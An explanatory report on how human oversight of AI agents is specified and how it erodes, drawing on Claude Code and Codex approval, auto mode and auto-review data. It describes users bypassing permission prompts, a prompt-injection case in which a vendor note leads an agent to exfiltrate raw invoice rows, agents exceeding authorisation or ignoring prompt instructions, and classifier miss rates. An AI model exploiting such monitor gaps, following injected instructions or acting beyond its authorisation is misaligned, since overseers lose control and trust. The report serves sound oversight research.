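# Human oversight requirements for AI agents: fixed thresholds or rules that depend on context

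## What an oversight requirement contains and how it can weaken

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money, whereas a chatbot only produces text. There is no generally agreed definition, but a typical one describes an agent as doing some planning, deciding and acting independently, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. This description comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). What an agent can do depends only partly on its model. For example, a mediocre model with access to a company's bank account can do more harm than a brilliant one without it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists four components: the model; the surrounding software that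 gives it tools, memory and permissions; the environment it acts on; and the person or institution that delegates authority to it.

Whoever delegates that authority has to settle when a person must look at what the agent does. An oversight requirement is a rule that settles it, by stating when a person must approve, watch or later check the agent's actions. Take a firm that lets an agent pay its invoices. The agent reads each bill, matches it to an order and sends the money. The firm might write any of these requirements:

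- "A person approves every payment."
- "A person approves payments above $500."
- "Approval is proportionate to the risk."

### Approving, monitoring and checking afterwards

Human oversight of an agent comes in three kinds. With approval, the agent shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action, and waits for the answer before acting. With monitoring, the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. With checking afterwards, a person reads the record of what the agent did, repairs what they still can, and changes the agent's instructions or permissions for next time.

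*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an approver as a gate and a monitor as a switch. Nothing passes the gate until a human acts, whereas the switch lets a human redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If a clerk overseeing invoices does nothing, an agent that needs approval leaves them unpaid, while an agent under monitoring pays them. The two rules can look nearly identical on a screen, where one is "pay when the clerk clicks yes" and the other is "pay in ten minutes unless the clerk clicks no." Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role differs in kind between them, and object to an older scale that treats them as adjacent levels of automation.

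Whether oversight counts as monitoring or as checking afterwards depends more on whether the action has taken effect than on how much time has passed. Suppose the agent queues the day's payments and at five o'clock sends any that the clerk has not removed. Baum and Laux would class that as monitoring with a delay, since the clerk can still stop a payment. A review of last week's payments can only influence later ones. The difference matters most for actions nobody can undo. If an agent asks for permission after such an action, Zhu and Cai write, it has only given notice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases among the irreversible acts for which later review alone may not be enough.

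Writers on human oversight don't use its terms consistently. Many refer to a human in the loop (approving), on the loop (monitoring) or, as in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures taken before or during an action, and "oversight" for review afterwards and for governance. A requirement that contains only the words "human oversight" therefore leaves unclear whether a person must approve actions, monitor them or review them afterwards.

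### The four parts of a requirement

A complete oversight requirement specifies what it applies to, what triggers it, what level of oversight it calls for, and who decides whether the trigger has been met. The invoice rules vary widely in how fully they cover these parts.

| Rule | Attaches to | Trigger | Level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | Each payment | Any payment | Approval | Nobody needs to |
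| Above $500 | Each payment | Amount over $500 | Approval above the line, unstated below it | Payment software, by comparing two numbers |
| Proportionate to risk | Presumably each payment | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

All three attach to an action. A requirement can also attach to a model, as when an AI company commits to stated safeguards once a model reaches a preset level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Or it can attach to a use, as when a regulator authorises software to read only one kind of medical scan. The choice matters when something changes. If the firm replaces the model inside its invoice agent, a rule about payments still applies, but a rule about the old model no longer covers anything.

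Triggers vary. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and at boundaries that users set, such as a spending limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that a designer writes into the specification from reviews that the coordinating software requests while the agent is running, for example because costs are accumulating. Even a numerical trigger must specify what it applies to. The $500 might apply to one invoice, one supplier or a month's total, and the sentence does not specify which.

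Somebody or something must also evaluate a trigger at some point. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government cybersecurity agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation evaluates the agent's permissions only once, when it deploys it. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

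Oversight can vary in amount as well as kind. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues point out in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that monitoring may cover every output or selected samples. *Recursive Governance* (2026) offers a finer scale with five steps: a person approves every action; actions run after a timeout unless a person intervenes; a person reviews the logs daily; a person sees only the exceptions; nobody reviews individual actions. Approval can also demand more or less of the reviewer. IMDA's options range from a plain yes or no, through editing the agent's plan, to a written justification for high-risk actions. An approval can also remain in force after the action that prompted it. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files lasts for a single session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command.

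A requirement can easily omit who decides, as the proportionate rule does. It could be a clerk, a manager, an automated reviewer (a separate model or classifier that allows, blocks or escalates proposed actions) or the agent itself. If the invoice agent decides which payments are risky, the requirement depends on the judgement of the system it is meant to check. *Recursive Governance* is unusually explicit about who decides, requiring the head of the business line to assign an agent's impact score, from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it. To enforce approval, IMDA advises firms to build it into the system's controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

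### Fixed thresholds and context-indexed requirements

To compare the designs precisely, let L be the required level of oversight, with 3 for approval, 2 for monitoring, 1 for a later check and 0 for none.

The rule that a person approves every payment makes L a constant, L = 3. The $500 rule makes L a step function of one measured variable, the amount x. It sets L(x) = 3 if x > 500, but the firm still has to choose a level for payments of $500 or less, perhaps L(x) = 1. The proportionate rule makes L a function of several assessed variables, L = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). These might be the amount, how long the firm has dealt with the supplier, whether the bank details have changed since the last invoice, whether the bank could recall the money, and who would suffer from a mistake. Nobody has written down f, so somebody has to work it out case by case.

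Both the constant and the step function are fixed thresholds, meaning requirements set in advance that leave nothing to judge at the time. A fixed threshold demands either one level of oversight everywhere or a level that switches at one preset line. The proportionate rule is a context-indexed requirement, whose level depends on an assessment of several features of the situation. (Lawyers and economists will recognise a relative of their distinction between rules and standards.)

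An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works on defence surveillance under a national law that makes humans responsible for lethal decisions. The law's oversight requirement is a constant, because it rules out mere monitoring however good the technology becomes. The EU's AI Act, as Langer and colleagues paraphrase it, instead requires oversight of high-risk systems to be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use.

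Between these ends the designs lie on a scale, and a rule's place on it depends mostly on how much someone has to judge at the time. Counting the rule's variables is not enough to determine this. Software can apply "Approve if the amount exceeds $500, or the supplier is less than a month old, or the bank details have changed" without any judgement, even though the rule has three variables. "Approve if the payment looks odd" needs a great deal of judgement with only one. Some judgement tends to return even when limits are set in advance because, as Manheim and Homewood explain, control requires either predefined limits or a human decision on the spot, so a person has to decide wherever the limits are incomplete.

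Many working rules combine fixed thresholds with assessments of context. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first applies rules that block dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. These rules are fixed, but writing them means sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, scored every type of IT support ticket for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, then assigned each type to a tier with a preset degree of autonomy. Dayos assesses the context once per ticket type, in advance, and then applies the result mechanically. A firm can also add a floor to an otherwise flexible rule, meaning a minimum level of oversight that no assessment of context can lower.

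### Three routes of erosion

Erosion is the loss of a requirement's protective force over time. It can happen by amendment, by reclassification or by decay in practice.

A firm can weaken an oversight requirement by amending its text. For example, after suppliers complain about late payment, it might raise the threshold for human oversight from $500 to $5,000. Anyone who compares the old policy with the new one can see the change, and probably who signed it.

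Reclassification moves cases into a lighter level of oversight without changing the rule's text. Under the $500 rule, a supplier's $1,200 bill can arrive as three $400 invoices, none of which reaches a person. Under the proportionate rule, a manager can simply start rating a supplier's payments as low risk because the last forty went through without trouble. A firm can weaken even the rule covering every payment by deciding that a recurring monthly charge is a "subscription" and not a payment.

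Oversight decays in practice when it stops catching errors even though the text and the classification haven't changed. The clerk now gets two hundred prompts a day, clicks yes on each within a couple of seconds, and approves a forged invoice along with the rest. The log shows perfect compliance, but the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, has fallen. IMDA advises firms to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to answer, since few rejections and quick answers may signal rubber-stamping. But a careful clerk would also reject few actions if the agent hardly ever made a mistake, so a low rejection rate is ambiguous unless the firm knows how many bad payments there were to catch.

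Loosening a requirement may also be deliberate and sensible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on agents that favours graduated autonomy, in which the people responsible for an agent may relax the approvals it needs as it demonstrates reliability. The firm ends up worse protected if the agent's errors have fallen by less than the scrutiny has. Amending the requirement records the decision to loosen it, whereas reclassification and decay can weaken it considerably without anyone deciding to do so.

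### Why growing capability adds pressure

As agents become more capable, they do more work, and this first affects the person who reviews it. An agent that once paid twenty invoices a day may later pay two thousand and negotiate the terms as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also raise an older concern from automation research, that operators get less practice as a system does more. A clerk who no longer handles invoices, for example, may slowly forget what a false one looks like.

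Tasks also get longer. Once the firm asks its agent to close the month's accounts, a payment may be one of hundreds of steps and depend on earlier ones that the clerk never saw. Zhu and Cai explain that a person who approves the overall plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step, while a person who sees every step may miss the one that matters. The easy response is to treat approval of the whole task as approval of each payment within it, which is reclassification, though it can look like tidying up the procedure.

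People trust an agent more as it builds a good record. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* largely expect to keep a person in the loop at first and move to monitoring later. One of them, discussing the energy industry, describes building confidence until "we can incrementally release the human". As trust grows, people see less risk in the same payment and pay less attention to the prompt. That trust may be well founded, but it is a problem for an oversight requirement because a good record with ordinary invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a forged one.

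Finally, waiting for approval matters more as agents get faster. An agent that takes an hour to process a bill loses little by waiting for a clerk, but one that takes a second spends nearly all its time idle. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, which is that it works without people. This puts pressure on the text of the rule, and the obvious way to relieve it is to raise the $500 threshold. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes relieving some of this pressure by having the software hold back only the steps that depend on the unapproved action and carry on with the others. The forged invoice would wait for the clerk while the agent finished the rest of the month's accounts.

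## Requiring a person to approve every action

The simplest oversight requirement is that a person approves every action before the agent takes it. Much of the evidence on this rule comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It writes software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each such action unless they had changed the settings, so its records show how people respond to the rule after months of use.

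### What happens at an approval prompt

The user describes a task, and the model proposes an action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Before the command runs, the software around the model checks it against a list of permission rules. It checks the rules that deny commands first, then those that require the user's approval, then those that allow commands, and it applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, the software asks the user for approval.

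Anthropic's documentation gives an example of the prompt a user sees before an agent runs a project's tests. The prompt contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four possible answers. The user can say yes, say yes and skip future prompts for commands that begin the same way, say yes and hand later approvals to an automated reviewer, or say no. A plain no stops the agent, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

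In Claude Code, as in Tencent's CodeBuddy, answering "don't ask again" when asked to approve a shell command adds a permanent rule to the project's settings, while permission to edit files expires when the session ends. Claude Code's software enforces all these rules outside the model, so no instruction in the model's prompt can loosen them.

Even in this mode, which Anthropic now calls Manual, the approval requirement isn't entirely fixed. Claude Code runs commands that only read, such as listing a folder's contents, without a prompt, and somebody had to decide which commands count as read-only. The list includes `find`, which searches for files. But `find` can also delete the files it finds, so Claude Code prompts when the command includes the delete option.

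### The case for asking every time

A firm that requires a person to approve every action doesn't have to predict which actions are safe enough to exempt. This is hard to predict from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. Its effects depend on the files in the workspace, so the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

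Requiring approval for every action also makes audits easy, because an auditor only has to check that each action has an approval on record, not judge how risky it was. Nobody can quietly move a case to a lighter level of oversight, because the rule has none, though someone could still argue that something doesn't count as an action.

Some experimental evidence also supports requiring approval for every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Another group wrote standing rules beforehand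 ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They got fewer prompts but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

### One dangerous command per session

The results look much worse when bad requests are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it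 did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught it about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. The fall also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not report whether it placed that command at random, and testers who had already gone through fifty prompts may simply be people who click quickly.

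The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Three interviewees pay less attention to prompts when the agent runs in a controlled environment, and 31% of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more careful than they would be alone.

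Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and published the result in the same article that announced the end of approval by default. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that people who click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the replacement, especially about how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

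Two experiments from outside the company found higher catch rates: Yan's and one reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In the second, 80 volunteers each made twelve approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Catch rate |
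|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 adults who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

These studies differ in more than the frequency of bad requests. Yan described every action in plain language, for instance, and some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. But frequency is a plausible reason for much of the gap, since a person who has just refused one request has a reason to read the next. In how often bad requests appear, real work is much closer to the 1,053-tester experiment than to the other two. A developer's catch rate may well be above 13.6%, but an experiment in which half the requests are bad is a poor way to estimate it.

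### How users got round the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic expects most prompts to concern safe, routine commands.

The company compares this with the 39% of whole-task plans that users reject. That suggests the same people do read when a question interests them, though the two kinds of rejection mean different things. Users often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, and the button for it reads "No, keep planning". People also care more about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, which is mostly what approval prompts concern.

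Users' efforts to avoid prompts are harder to explain away. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command starting with the name of an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows "any Python command" effectively allows anything. The share of users with hand-made rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

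The default did not change during this time, so a firm whose policy read "we use the standard setting, under which a person approves each command" would have had no sentence to correct. The reflexive clicking is the plainest example of decay in practice. The hand-made rules are closer to amendment, but each user amends only a private copy of the requirement, in a settings file that the firm's compliance staff may never open. Anthropic then openly amended the default itself. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans started with the automated reviewer, and according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, recent versions do the same on every plan.

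Surveys by people who don't sell the product had similar results. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle prompts: 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected to frequent prompts because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including destructive commands and reading secret files. They found that 64% often approve at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more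 likely to often approve at least one kind without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). Heavier users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts, but the association held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These results suggest that a firm can't fix the problem just by telling its staff about the risks, though they don't show that warnings make people careless.

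*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. The reports can't show how often approval prevented harm, because they leave out commands that users refused.

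### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users approve individual actions less often, but they continue to supervise the agent. Approval of each action was still the default when Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* appeared in February 2026. It reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns (a turn being one stretch of the agent's work) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

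Anthropic interprets the data to mean that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent as they learn where it goes wrong, and that oversight is effective when they can step in when it matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also interprets the data as showing that oversight is changing form, though it describes per-action oversight as "already showing strain". A developer who watches the work and redirects it when needed is plausibly a better supervisor than one who routinely approves every action.

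The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues ranked their reasons similarly, with 65% intervening because the agent has misunderstood the task and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well for keeping work on course but less well for stopping a deletion, which may be over before anyone has read the message about it.

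The rise may also have other explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its own default pushed newcomers towards approval. It adds that software is unusually easy to test before release, so people in other fields may not be able to supervise this way. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such people may have differed from casual users from the start. Among business customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

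Whether the shift from approving actions to monitoring them weakens oversight depends on how many harmful actions people stop before and after it. The February study counted only how often people intervened. The August experiment helps with the first number. If its figures are roughly right, approval prompts stopped perhaps one dangerous command in seven, and fewer late in a long session, so most of the protection was already gone before users turned the prompts off. Monitoring may well be better for catching ordinary mistakes, but there is little evidence that it works any better for the rare destructive command. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer's screen, in which the strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

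Anthropic argues from its February data that rules requiring a person to approve every action will create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively. The evidence supports the claim about approval rules fairly well, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells autonomous AI. Its preferred approach would be harder to audit, since someone would have to judge whether oversight is effective instead of counting approvals.

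### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than too many prompts, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Catching a rare error takes attention, a grasp of what the agent is doing and skill at the task, and in their view supervising agents wears away all three. Approving routine requests rewards a fast, habitual response. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes the habit worse. People also lose practice as agents improve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for its failures.

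Requiring approval for every action could also create a feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on signs of user approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent trained on those approvals could learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without careful review.

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent. The person who approved the action still carries the responsibility, and so becomes what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. An easily audited approval log is one of the main attractions of requiring approval for every action, but the log is evidence only that somebody clicked yes.

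The evidence for these claims is uneven. The 1,053-tester experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session, with the reservations above. The evidence that people grow more careless over months comes mainly from self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about lasting loss of skill largely on research into chatbots and older automation, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan that is still unfolding. Users of Claude Code have adapted, mostly by reducing the number of prompts they see.

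### Better prompts and approval of whole plans

A more hopeful reply is that people miss things because the prompts are bad. Hossain and colleagues give an example close to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, and the file name is unremarkable. Even a careful reader of that prompt would miss the problem, which lies in how the agent made the file.

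One study tested four versions of the approval prompt, with 20 people on each. With the conventional version, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and also including the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The last version arranged the same facts around one sentence about the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and people approved 24.2%. Most of the reduction came from giving people more information. The further reduction from arranging it better was too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

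That is a real improvement, but it slowed people down. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the best prompt and 16.3 with the conventional one. At those speeds, a clerk with two hundred prompts a day would spend nearly two hours on them instead of just under one. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests. Each volunteer made only twelve decisions, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read the better prompt the fiftieth time. By that point, the testers in Anthropic's study were catching about one command in twenty.

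Giving reviewers more information can also make oversight worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they reviewed lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are part of the answer, but they also want to change the job through enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving an action. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large version of this test, and a firm could run a small one on its own clerks. The firm would then know how many of the bad requests its clerks catch, which it can't learn from an approval log.

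The alternative is to ask for approval less often, and for larger decisions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with these proposals. But the first option Anthropic offers the user is to accept the plan and let the automated reviewer handle the steps, so approving the plan can replace approving each action. In the invoice case, the plan was to send the auditor summary totals, and a careful clerk would have been right to approve it, but the agent went wrong afterwards, when it read the vendor's note.

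## Scaling approval to the risk of each action

Most of what an agent does is harmless, so a firm can reserve human attention for the few actions that could do real damage, provided it has a rule for identifying them. Anthropic and OpenAI have built such rules into widely used coding agents. Anthropic's version is called auto mode, and OpenAI's, which is part of Codex, is called auto-review. In both, an automated reviewer decides most of the cases that would once have gone to a person.

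### Choosing the variables and setting the levels

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent also has a coding agent that maintains its payment software. The agent has finished a change and is about to upload, or "push", the code to a repository, which stores a project's files and their history online. The command looks much the same whether the repository is public or private (visible only to the firm's staff), but the risk is very different.

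| Variable | Private repository | Public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The firm can delete the code | Strangers may already have copied it |
| Reach | The firm's programmers | Anyone |
| Sensitivity of the data | Matters if the code contains a password | Matters for any confidential code |
| Destination | Inside the firm's control | Outside it |
| Did the user ask? | "Save my work" probably covers it | "Save my work" doesn't |

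The firm can then assign levels. An upload to its own private repository might need only a check afterward (L = 1), while an upload to a public repository needs approval (L = 3).

An ordered list of rules is a safer way to combine the variables than adding up a score for each one, because in a sum several reassuring features can outweigh an alarming one. An upload to a familiar repository, at the user's request, would score well even if the code contained the password to the firm's bank account. With ordered rules, the firm can look for passwords first and block the upload if it finds one, whatever the other variables are.

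Software can check some variables, such as whether a repository is public. Only the firm knows which repositories it trusts and which data it considers sensitive, so it has to write that down in advance. A person or a model has to judge each time whether an instruction such as "save my work" covers a particular upload.

Fixed patterns are of limited use for matching approval to risk. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in controls. A classifier estimated that the controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' labels suggested a lower figure. For example, no permission pattern inspects the content of an upload, so none can enforce "never commit secrets".

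### How auto mode handles the upload

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode runs each proposed action through a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies determines the outcome.

1. Claude Code applies the same permission rules as under manual approval, but suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any program, such as the "any Python command" rules that many users had written.
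2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. Edits to certain protected files are an exception.
3. A separate model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else and allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user starts getting approval prompts again.

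Anthropic's configuration guide describes the order of precedence among the classifier's rules. Some rules block actions unconditionally. The built-in one covers data exfiltration (sending code or secrets somewhere they shouldn't go). Nothing the user types can lift that block, so a user who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Other rules block destructive actions by default but allow them if they match a listed exception or the user explicitly requests them. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a repository's history, but "force-push this branch" does.

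Uploading the payment code is neither a read nor a file edit, so it goes to the classifier unless the firm has written a rule about uploads. By default, auto mode allows uploads to the private repository the agent is already working in, but the classifier still checks the content and blocks passwords. The default rules block the agent from sending the same code to a public repository because the code comes from a private one. A firm that wants a person to see every upload can add a rule that forces a prompt, which auto mode will follow.

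### How Codex's auto-review handles the upload

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and, by default, blocks network access. The agent works inside the sandbox without review. When it needs to do something the sandbox forbids, it requests permission, and a second Codex agent answers in place of the user. An upload needs the network, so both versions would reach this reviewer under the default settings.

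According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a condensed record of the conversation and the exact request, and can occasionally look up missing facts. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the agent has to find a materially safer way or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal.

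*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that with auto-review, Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. In an illustration based on 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, the agent took 9,280 within the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so a person answered three requests instead of 720. These figures measure convenience, and whether the arrangement is safe depends on which actions were among the 713 approved.

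Much of each system consists of fixed rules. The sandbox boundary is a fixed threshold, and the reviewer doesn't assess actions that stay inside it. Auto mode has a fixed exemption for edits to project files, fixed deny rules, and a fixed number of blocks after which control returns to the user. If the classifier fails to produce a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. An evaluation of either product should therefore consider where the fixed rules apply as well as how good the reviewer is.

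### Results from the two companies

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the planted commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Keeping the person as a second check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent's mistakes are often harder to recognise.

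The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

Users chose their own mode, though, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if oversight works equally well in both modes. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is in either mode.

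Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is some of the better evidence for judging actions in context, since the improvement came largely from this added information.

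Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under auto-review. The difference reflects the models more than the reviewers, since the success rates without any reviewer were 0.09% and 19.03%. Auto mode therefore had almost no attacks to stop that would have worked, while auto-review stopped about 70% of them.

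The companies' earlier technical posts report less favourable figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

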